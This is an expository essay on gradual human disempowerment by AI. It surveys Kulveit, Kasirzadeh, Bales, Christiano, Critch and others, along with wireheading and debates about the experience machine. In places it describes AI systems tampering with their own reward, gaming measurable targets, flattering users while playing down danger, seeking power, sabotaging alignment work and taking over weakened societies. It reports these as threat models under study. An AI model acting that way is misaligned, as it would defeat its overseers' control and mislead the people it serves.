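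A shared cause makes it much more likely that all three fail. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of ceasing to serve people. All three would fail in 0.8 per cent of cases if the chances were independent, and in 20 per cent if a single cause always made them fail together. The real degree of dependence is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody has measured it.

The systems also affect one another. According to Kulveit and colleagues, economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, while cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Companies that profit from replacing workers can fund politicians who will allow it and media that will praise it, and the resulting policies make those companies richer.

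Redistribution shows the difficulty most clearly. If AI takes people's jobs, a government could tax the companies that own the AI and pay everyone an income. This might relieve poverty very well, but it would move the problem from the economy to the state, which *Gradual Disempowerment* treats as shifting the burden. People would lose the influence they had over employers who needed them. They would depend instead on a government that does not need their work or their taxes and could reduce the payments or attach conditions to them. They would have to rely on elections and public opinion to keep that government in check, and AI would be changing those too.

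People can depend on state payments and still have political power. Pensioners in many democracies depend on the state, and politicians are afraid to offend them. But pensioners live among workers who pay for those pensions and expect to receive their own, so they are weak evidence about a country where almost everyone depended on the state. People given shares in the companies instead of an allowance would be less exposed to a change of government, but they would still need courts to enforce their ownership.

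The connections between the systems could also help people. A government that stayed under public control could limit what companies did with their money, and a hostile public could make some uses of AI unprofitable. The argument holds only if AI weakens all three systems faster than people can use the strongest to repair the others. Kulveit and his co-authors show how that could happen, but not that it is likely, and 80,000 Hours is also very uncertain about the likelihood. Some critics expect an AI or a small group to seize power before the process gets very far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a sociological critique, disputes gradual scenarios in general.

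People have won back power from kings and companies before, so the case also has to explain why this loss would be permanent. One reason power might be harder to win back this time is that people would lose skills. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising what AI does for them lose the ability to do it. A country whose power-grid engineers have only just retired can still train new ones, but after two generations it might have nobody left to teach them, and it might not survive the interruption to its electricity supply while they learned.

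### Smaller harms and a final shock

The societies that Kulveit and his co-authors describe may keep running smoothly as people lose their influence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a gradual path that ends in breakdown instead. She contrasts it with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

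She breaks the process into stages borrowed from the study of complex systems. A local fault occurs, such as an error in one AI's output. It spreads to other systems that rely on that output, and they make it worse. Feedback loops can then carry the damage back through the same systems. The whole system may absorb such faults for a long time, but past a certain threshold a small disturbance can change it abruptly.

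Her illustration, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Fake material is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets and set off riots, disinformation prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

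The story clearly shows how separate problems could compound, but it illustrates the final step less well. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, even a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. The attack in the story blacks out much of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the preceding years of decay.

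She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most of the disrupted economies did recover.

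Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would miss it. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network would need thresholds to watch for, which she leaves to later research. Until somebody sets them, it will be hard to distinguish a society approaching collapse from one that merely has many problems.

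Researchers who worry about extinction often argue with those who worry about discrimination, surveillance and false information. Her account offers them common ground. If such harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, working to reduce them also helps prevent extinction.

Chin puts this path and gradual disempowerment in one category, "gradual loss of control", but the two call for different precautions. Spare power stations and food reserves would help a society survive Kasirzadeh's final shock, but would do little for the people in Kulveit's scenario, whose hospitals and power grids might be more reliable than ever. If AIs also ran the reserves, a country would need its people even less.

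### A polycrisis among many powers

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales connects these accounts to each other and to takeover. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that various people and human institutions hold power in the coming decades, with no single dominant actor. He also assumes that change is slow enough for people to follow, at least with AI tools, and that nobody builds an AI with insatiable goals. These assumptions exclude the usual elements of a takeover story, and Bales asks whether AI could still lead to an existential catastrophe.

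Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another worse, and that together they could destroy humanity's long-term potential. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and growing inequality. His main contribution is a general explanation of how they interact. Some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with problems, which makes all the others more damaging.

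He describes four ways this could happen. Inequality and unemployment could produce unrest and weaken the state, as the scholar Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have argued from history. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health service. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to act. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

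Bales then sees three routes to catastrophe. In the first, whoever has the best AI gains ever more power and uses surveillance and automated armies to keep it. In the second, which he calls systemic control loss, competition leads groups to hand most decisions to AI, until no human is in control. This is close to Kulveit's account, but Bales adds that AIs may do best when they pursue something easy to measure, such as national income. A country could raise its income through heavily polluting industry that left people worse off. Governments already make this mistake, but more capable systems could make it on a larger scale.

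The remaining route is that losing power step by step could make an AI takeover easier. An AI might need extraordinary abilities to seize power from a healthy society, but it would need much less if people had already given AIs control of the army and the economy and were too divided to respond. Concentrated power may also be easier to capture. Bales mentions one explanation of why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, which is that power in the south was concentrated, so a single victory could win much of it.

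A multipolar world may therefore be only a stage on the way to a world with a single ruler. Bales says that his assumptions describe the starting conditions and do not restrict the outcome. If so, measures against a gradual loss of power could also reduce the risk of takeover, and people who disagree about which danger is greater would have some reason to support the same measures.

Bales claims only that this path is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares his method to how NASA plans for failures in a space mission without first proving they will occur. For the same reason, he concentrates on how things could go wrong and mostly sets aside ways AI might help, such as strengthening cyber defences or making governments more capable. He also acknowledges that one harm can sometimes prevent others, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. His argument shows that the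 harms could reinforce one another, but the overall risk depends on how often they would do so and how often they would provoke a useful response.

### Proposals without a plan

Kulveit and his co-authors propose four kinds of response, one of which is to measure how much influence people and AIs each have over the economy, culture and politics, so that societies notice a decline in human influence before it has gone too far. Boudreaux suggests concrete signs to watch: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. These signs would need careful interpretation, since people might stop overriding an AI either because it had become reliable or because they had stopped checking.

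They also want to limit AI's influence directly, through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates, and social norms that favour human agency. Mitchell's version of oversight, "strategic friction", builds in fixed points where a person has to engage with the work before it continues. This should help people keep their skills, but it also slows an organisation down. A company or country that adopts it alone is at the same disadvantage as the cautious firm in the two-firm game. Taxes have a further weakness if the government uses them to pay people an income, because that remedy shifts the burden to the state.

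Other measures would strengthen people's own position, including more robust democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can compete with other AIs. A delegate might allow a tenant to negotiate with a landlord's AI on equal terms. But if it had to consult the tenant at every step, it would lose to a faster rival, and if it didn't, the tenant would have handed over another decision to an AI.

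The fourth proposal is research into what Kulveit and his co-authors call ecosystem alignment, which means keeping a whole society of people and AIs in line with human values. They think it is not enough to make each AI do what its designers intend, and they have a research programme for ecosystem alignment but no method for achieving it. They also think that preventing disempowerment will take international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which rival states have often struggled to agree on. In their summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*, they concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

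## The case that pleasure without a role in society is a disaster

People could also give up their influence without any rival or ruler forcing them to. If machines supplied pleasure so reliably that nothing else seemed worth the effort, people might stop working, governing and raising children. This worry combines two harms that can occur separately, that people neglect everything but pleasure and that nobody needs them any more. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, people take a drug whenever they are unhappy but still have jobs. A miner whose pit closes can lose his place in the community without gaining any pleasure.

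### Wireheading in rats, people and machines

Human wireheading means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly, through drugs, brain stimulation or tailored media, instead of through the activities that used to bring it. The word comes from experiments on rats by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that Olds noticed a rat kept going back to a place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The experimenters built a device that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat worked hard and persistently to get more.

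Olds and Milner never measured whether their rats would press the lever until they starved, as a popular version of the story claims, because they killed the rats to examine them (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018, *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*). Rats in a later experiment did starve themselves for stimulation, but the researchers needed them alive and recorded only weight loss. In drug experiments, most monkeys with almost unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, though three of five given another stimulant survived the month-long experiment.

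In 1986, doctors described a woman who had electrodes implanted to relieve chronic pain, one of which also aroused her sexually. She came to use it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back. She also had frequent attacks of anxiety. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the brain has two connected systems, roughly for "wanting" and "liking", and a device that drives the first may do little for the second. To be content, people would need something they kept enjoying, so a population hooked on such a device could be miserable as well as idle.

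In human wireheading, people stop working while the machines keep running, but computer scientists also use the word for a fault in AI itself. Developers often train an AI by giving it a numerical reward for good work, and an AI able to tamper with that number could raise it without doing the work. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), mention Eurisko, an early self-improving program in which one rule interfered with the program's own measure of usefulness. They suggest that an AI governing the world might do the same and stop working, along with everything it controlled.

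### How it could spread without anyone planning it

Electrodes are an unlikely route for now. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the operation costs 30,000 to 50,000 dollars and carries a 3 per cent chance of a brain haemorrhage. Stimulation from outside the skull is safer but cannot yet target the reward system precisely. Drugs reach that system more cheaply. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin and morphine make rats more responsive to the kind of self-stimulation that Olds and Milner discovered. In 2015, scientists engineered yeast to produce an opioid, so users might eventually brew such drugs at home, where the police could not easily cut off the supply. But most people already know that hard drugs are dangerous and avoid them.

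Tailored media and artificial companions require no surgery or illegal drugs. An AI could adjust a game's plot, sounds and characters to maximise one player's enjoyment. A companion could be patient, interested and available at any hour. Turchin and Denkenberger think sexual robots might lower birth rates, and compare the robots to pets, which can satisfy some of the desire to look after a child. Unlike a friend, an artificial companion would not suffer if its owner stopped calling, unless it could feel.

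Companies could bring about general wireheading without planning to, by competing to offer slightly more enjoyable products. Suppose people use the leading entertainment service for two hours a day, and every year a version that holds them 5 per cent longer wins the market. They will use it for about four hours a day after 14 years and about eight after 28. A company that limited its customers to two hours would lose them to its rivals, much as the cautious firm loses in the two-firm game.

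This process is limited because people who spend all day being entertained usually cannot pay for it. A basic income, which the state pays to everyone, would remove that limit, and Turchin and Denkenberger expect mass unemployment and basic income together to help the pleasure industry grow. But competition could also reduce the time people spend on entertainment, because some customers regret the hours they lose and a company can make money by helping them stop. Demand for that help would depend on whether people still had something else to do with their time.

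Turchin and Denkenberger's classification sorts AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause them. It lists a "superaddictive drug" among the dangers of narrow AI, meaning AI that is good only at particular tasks, when that AI is not an agent. The drug might combine AI-made entertainment with brain modification. In one scenario, it attracts people who have lost their jobs, feel useless and live on a basic income. In another entry, a far more powerful AI that means well might stimulate people's brains to make them happy, or give them the tools to do it themselves.

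The classification counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so it excludes an idle, contented population that kept up its numbers, even though such a population could have lost most of the potential value of its future. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that wireheading alone would kill everyone, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time. A variety of pleasures offers some protection, since searching for different ones is much like ordinary life. Over many generations, natural selection would favour people who resisted wireheading. Turchin and Denkenberger worry more that it could lower birth rates and weaken a society until something else destroyed it. The most dangerous kind would be cheap and easy to use, seem harmless at first and do its damage slowly, so people might recommend it to their friends instead of fleeing it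 as they would a plague.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have long asked whether a life of artificial pleasure is bad for the person living it. The most famous version of the question is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine can give a person any experience, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. Everything feels real, and the user does not remember plugging in. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the choice is for life. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everyone can use one, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

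Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine. He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. If hedonism were true, people who cared only about their own good should accept the machine, because it offers more pleasure. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, and because they want to be a certain kind of person and to live in contact with reality.

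The refusals do not prove hedonism false, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The argument is that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it. That argument is weaker if something else explains the refusals equally well.

### What the surveys found

Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, tested another explanation in 2010 by reversing the question. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to the reader's door, apologises, and explains that the reader's whole life so far has taken place in an experience machine. He then asks whether the reader would like to unplug.

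De Brigard gave different groups of students different accounts of the life waiting outside. When it was life in a high-security prison, only 3 of 24 (13 per cent) chose reality. A hedonist would avoid prison too, so this figure doesn't prove that people simply prefer whatever life they already have, though it is often cited as proof. The other versions are more informative. When the life outside was that of a rich artist in Monaco, only half chose reality, even though it also offered more pleasure. When the story gave no details, 54 per cent chose reality, compared with 41 per cent when it said that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

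These answers suggest status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. However, the groups were small, and *Experience machine experiments* summarises another reading from Basil Smith, that refusing to unplug may be rational because it would mean losing every friend and relative the person had ever known.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) reports putting Nozick's own question to 79 first-year students, 66 of whom (84 per cent) preferred reality. He then changed the story in stages, giving each version to different students. Removing irrelevant details lowered the share choosing reality by about 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the students would do themselves, lowered it by about 12 more. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine,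 so neither choice would preserve the status quo. This change lowered the share by another 12 points, to about 45 per cent.

By this measure, status quo bias directly explains about 12 of the 40 points between the first version and the last. It may explain up to 24 if choosing for a stranger works mainly by removing attachment to one's own life. An earlier round of Weijers's survey supports the smaller figure. There, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) thought a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine should connect, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) when he had not. The bias is therefore real but explains well under half of the refusals. Even in the last version, nearly half the students thought a stranger should give up a great deal of pleasure for reality. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers had called status quo bias the best explanation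 of people's refusals. In his later paper, he concludes more cautiously that the improved story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept all these figures and still deny that reality is good in itself. People care about many things besides their own good, and some of Weijers's students refused because they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. About a third of those who refused seemed to reject some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr found similar problems with the answers of 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of other people. A hedonist would also expect people to learn to prefer reality, because false beliefs about food, friends or money usually make them suffer. They could easily come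 to value reality for its own sake even if it were only useful.

The hedonist can then ask what the person in the machine has lost. By design, no moment of that life feels any worse than it would if it were real. Anyone who calls the life worse must believe that people can be harmed in a way they can never notice. People with severe depression or constant pain might also think that only comfortable people are in a position to turn down happiness for the sake of reality. If the hedonist is right, a world of secure and lasting pleasure would be a great achievement, and people today who call it a disaster would be objecting on behalf of inhabitants who had no complaint.

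Several philosophers answer by comparing two lives that feel identical. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version he is just as happy, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most readers think the first life is better for him, although hedonism implies that the two are equally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object to comparisons of this kind because a real life can also do good for others, and readers may be counting that. Another weakness is that both lives contain the same amount of pleasure, so anyone with even slight doubts about hedonism should choose the real one in case reality matters.

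A 2021 survey by K. Inglis is closer to the future discussed here because its scenario includes everyone. She described a world in which every being capable of feeling is connected to a machine that supplies constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future to aim for. But the machine provides no other experiences, so some participants may have imagined boredom or disgust. A world of varied and absorbing pleasures might have attracted more support.

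Even a hedonist has reason to fear a society that gives up everything else for pleasure, because the pleasure might not last. People who had forgotten how to run their own affairs could not restore it if the machines failed or the machines' owners lost interest in providing it. Other theories of value add further objections and weigh them differently.

### What work provides besides pay

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But Second Life's users share it with other people, who can admire what they build and miss them when they log off. They can still have a social role, a position through which other people need and recognise them, whereas someone in Nozick's experience machine only feels needed. Losing one's role is therefore a separate harm from losing contact with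 reality, and it could happen to people who never used a machine for pleasure.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known account of what a role at work provides. She helped to study Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed during the Depression, and developed her theory in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982). The obvious purpose of a job is to earn money. Jahoda argued that it also supplies five things that people seldom notice until they lose them:

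- a structure for the day and week
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a share in purposes larger than one's own
- status and identity
- a reason to be active

People can find each of these elsewhere, in a church, a club or a political party. A job is unusual because it supplies all five even to people who came only for the wage. Someone who is tired, shy or discouraged still turns up on Monday, whereas a club relies on its members feeling like going. A basic income would replace the wage but would not provide the other five.

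The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda underrated money. He argued that unemployment hurts people largely because poverty and insecurity stop them from planning their lives. If he is right, a generous and secure income would prevent much of the harm. Studies of unemployed people cannot easily test this, because most unemployed people are also short of money. Many pensioners live happily without jobs, but they have a respected status and memories of the work that earned it, whereas someone whom no employer had ever needed would have neither.

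### The case for leaving work behind

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most jobs are bad for most people and are likely to get worse. Employers have great power over what workers do, and work is becoming less secure. A few people get a disproportionate share of the rewards, and work intrudes on workers' free time. Many people also dislike their jobs. Danaher argues that individuals can rarely escape these problems by choosing a better job, because they need an income and have to compete for it, but that automation could free everyone at once.

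Danaher is much less happy about automation outside work. If machines also make the discoveries, solve the moral problems and choose what people watch, people may become passive recipients of whatever happens. He considers two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to keep up with the machines, but he fears this might preserve the competition that makes work bad. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people stop trying to run the world and devote themselves to games and similar pursuits, with or without computers. The stakes would be low, but people could still develop skills, form friendships and achieve something difficult. Unlike the users of Nozick's experience machine, they would know they were playing and would choose their own moves.

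A league of serious players could supply most of what is on Jahoda's list, because it would have a calendar, team-mates, rankings and a reason to practise. The larger purpose is harder to replace, because a bridge team's victory matters mainly to people who play bridge. Danaher's solution is also what others in this debate fear most, since people who have retired into games no longer decide what happens outside them. His utopia is safe only if the people or systems that do decide continue to treat them well.

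In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes the problem further by imagining a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits and society is well governed. He calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy, because people can still fill their time with exercise, shopping, learning or raising children. Deep redundancy begins when effort in those activities becomes pointless too. A pill could keep a person fit without exercise, a program could choose better presents than the giver, and a robot might even be a better parent. Anyone who kept doing these things themselves would know there was an easier way to get a better result.

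Bostrom nevertheless thinks that life in such a world could be extremely good. He begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds rich experiences and activities that are worthwhile in themselves. Purpose is harder to secure. People could create some of it artificially by adopting goals that rule out shortcuts, such as reaching a summit on foot. They could also give each other purposes. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, no machine can do it for him. Traditions and promises to the dead can create similar tasks. But Bostrom is describing a future in which everything else has gone well, so his argument gives little reason for optimism about a society whose people lose their roles while its politics are failing.

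### Roles that need a human

A brother at a wedding has a role because somebody wants that particular person in it. Many family roles and friendships are like this. A machine might do everything a grandmother does and still not be the child's grandmother. Other roles could survive because people care about human achievement. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch humans play each other. People may also insist on human politicians to govern them, human clergy to perform weddings and human judges to try them, because they want someone who shares the human condition and can be held responsible for the decision. The law could reserve such posts for humans.

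The number of people these roles could occupy depends mainly on the size of the audience. Suppose everyone spends ten hours a week watching or being helped by others, and each performer or helper works ten hours a week. Only one person in 500 can have such a role if the average audience is 500, but one in five can if the average is five, as in coaching, small classes and amateur theatre. A society that wanted to keep people needed would therefore do better to support small groups than performers with large audiences.

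All these roles depend on other people's preferences, which could change if artificial singers, priests and friends became good enough. They also give people less power than work once did, because a strike by every chess player, choir and wedding singer would disappoint others but wouldn't interrupt essential services such as electricity.

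## The case that one AI, or a few people, remain the larger danger

Humanity could lose control without a takeover only if even the most powerful people, such as presidents, founders and large shareholders, gave up what they had spent their lives acquiring. Several AI safety researchers doubt that they would, unless the AIs were already working against them. These researchers worry more about AIs with their own goals, or about a few people with AIs that obey them.

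### Where an aligned company would go wrong

Paul Christiano questioned the Production Web scenario in the discussion after Critch's March 2021 post on it. A company whose AI really serves its shareholders can still automate everything, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as they do. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its owners' interests. If food or oxygen ran short, he would expect AIs that worked for people to try as hard to secure supplies as to build factories. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming would also have every reason to tell its board.

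Critch answered with the example of the board that tells its AI to stop checking in. Christiano counted this as misalignment, but Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what people want and the losses multiply, almost nothing is left after a million decisions. The calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company loses by spending money on people. Christiano thinks the disadvantage is tiny. He estimates that if the average person saves 99 per cent of their income and one person saves 95 per cent, that person's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about a third, and the person is still nearly 7,000 times richer than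 before. Taxes and wars redistribute wealth much faster.

Critch thinks small advantages can matter more than this if they change who makes the rules. He imagines two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group that cares more about efficiency gains influence too slowly to alarm either side's leaders. The group's companies make the country richer and more powerful. By the time the rival feels threatened, the country's leaders can no longer restrain the group, and the rival copies it. Christiano's calculation does not cover this case, because he assumes the person who saves less keeps what they own.

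Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would intervene. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were at least honest about an approaching catastrophe, leaders would know that they would die too, and they would be few enough to strike a bargain. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

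Another commenter answered with a version of the flash war, in which leaders might see their AIs do well at many other tasks and wrongly trust them to manage a military crisis. Shulman doubted that AIs powerful enough to be given control of nuclear weapons would be so bad at forecasting the danger.

### Christiano's own catastrophe without a ruler

Christiano (2019) does not think catastrophe requires a single dominant AI. In *What failure looks like*, he rejects the usual picture of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and describes two other ways things could go wrong.

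In the first, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. For example, a city might tell an AI to reduce reported crime. The AI could prevent crimes, or it could make them harder to report, and reported crime would fall either way. If the same thing happened with profits, test scores and opinion polls, society could get steadily worse while every indicator improved.

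The second is "going out with a bang". Training, like competition among companies or animals, can produce patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. *What failure looks like* warns that these patterns could come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly.

Neither version requires a single ruler, but both require AIs that do something other than what people want. The essay therefore makes a stronger case that a catastrophe could happen with many AIs than that one could happen with every AI aligned. Shulman also thought the essay's wording made the outcome sound too peaceful. He pointed out that any effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AIs in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome.

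In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such a change. Once a collective system of AIs is much more powerful than humans, almost everyone who does anything in the world, AIs included, will oppose reversing the change, even if no single AI is in charge.

Christiano wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story* to describe what he expects if alignment turns out to be hard, and noted that it resembles Critch's story in many ways. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that a combination of poor alignment and poor coordination made both stories plausible, and that neither would remain very plausible if people fixed one of those problems. On this reading, Christiano and Critch largely agree about how the disaster could happen, and disagree mainly about which problem is easier to prevent.

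### The "ten times less likely" estimate

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises similar doubts about the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors. Its author, who calls the post very rough notes after a couple of days' reading, can imagine all humans losing power even if people solve the technical problem of alignment. But he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

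The estimate leaves out futures in which AIs are somewhat misaligned, and those in which a few hundred people keep control while everyone else loses it. Tom finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing when it affects most people but not the owners of capital and AI. Someone could therefore accept his estimate and still expect to lose all influence.

Tom's first reason is that humans would, by default, own the machines. If AI does all the work, human wages disappear, but the income from the machines still goes to their owners, who could have AIs invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, people could make more AIs so cheaply that pay would fall to roughly the cost of running them, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

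Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more than they do now. He also doubted that people control income just because it is received in their name. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the king, who no longer has a real say in what happens to it. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Those with the most wealth and political influence are best placed to ensure that the state protects what they own.

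One commenter thought the comparison with kings supported the critics. English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to those two. The commenter thought this history was closer to a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others.

### Why leaders might let it happen

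Ownership would not protect the most powerful people if they gave away control themselves, but Tom finds it hard to see why they would. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could ask truthful AIs what was about to happen. They would also be few in number and deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then come out and take control of what the AIs had won.

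One of the paper's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly give up control. A person could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Those who accepted such a deal would gain power in the short term, which would pressure everyone else to do the same. Tom objected that they could instead hand control to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author replied that people might deliberately build power-seeking AIs even if they knew how to build safer ones.

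Good advice might not help much either. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggests a "law of conservation of wisdom", by which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences will not make them wiser. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists whether price controls would harm Venezuela, and they would have said yes. Byrnes sees little reason to think that being able to ask an AI would have changed the result. But his example is a policy that harmed other people, and leaders might listen more carefully to a warning that they were about to lose their own power.

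### Whether handing over control is bad

Tom also rejects the assumption that people are always worse off when AIs make the decisions. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in every respect. He compares leaving major decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and thinks that refusing to hand them over to AIs could be a grave mistake.

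Kulveit asked whom these AIs would be aligned to. If the American government's AIs served the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the AIs decided. If they served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship. Tom asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not protect the state's citizens, as the state is formally supposed to do.

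They also use "aligned" in more than one way. In a modest sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. In a much more demanding sense, it is aligned if it does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with AIs that are aligned in the modest sense, but not in the demanding one. Tom answered that even with modestly aligned AIs, he would worry about gradual disempowerment much less than about power-seeking AI, so their disagreement is not only about the definition.

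Tom's remaining reason is that a takeover or a coup might be irreversible before anyone could respond, whereas a gradual loss of power would give people years to study the problem, with better AI to help them. He also doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, could research the problem during those years. They would probably solve it unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would again be power-seeking AI.

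The co-authors reply that people may become less able to respond as the process continues, because losses in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another. Tom asked why the three would not instead help each other keep serving people, since they start out doing so fairly well. A co-author thought the feedback could have either effect.

Tom then tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries. Their AIs do not seek power, but they are misaligned enough to keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce for their own purposes. Anyone who wants to compete still has to use them. Most people prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and adopt ideologies that excuse what is happening. Tom found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large cultural change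 was unlikely.

### Whether aligned delegates would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that people with faithful AI representatives should be able to keep roughly the share of power they start with, because their AIs could copy any successful strategy a rival used. Researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption.

A co-author of the paper answered with a contest between two teams of humans and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The more powerful team survives. The co-author predicted that Team A would win and that its humans would lose power.

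Greenblatt replied that Team B's AI could compete in the same way and still let its humans ultimately decide how to use the resources. Keeping them alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth today costs about 1 per cent of world income. Another commenter objected that people want to live comfortably, which costs much more.

If alignment takes extra time, the cautious team does become less likely to win, and Greenblatt gave a rough calculation of how much. Suppose the cautious team, Team B, is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind Team A to three months ahead. With no delay, it wins half the time. If it spends an extra month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which is a one in three chance. If the safety work has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, Team B has a one in six chance of winning with an aligned AI. Greenblatt thinks the cautious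 team has to accept this disadvantage only once, and he would call its defeat a failure of alignment. The co-author expects trade-offs between safety and performance to keep arising, partly because checking an AI thoroughly takes a lot of resources and reckless rivals will skip it. If each new round cut Team B's chances by two-thirds, three rounds would leave it with one twenty-seventh of its original chance.

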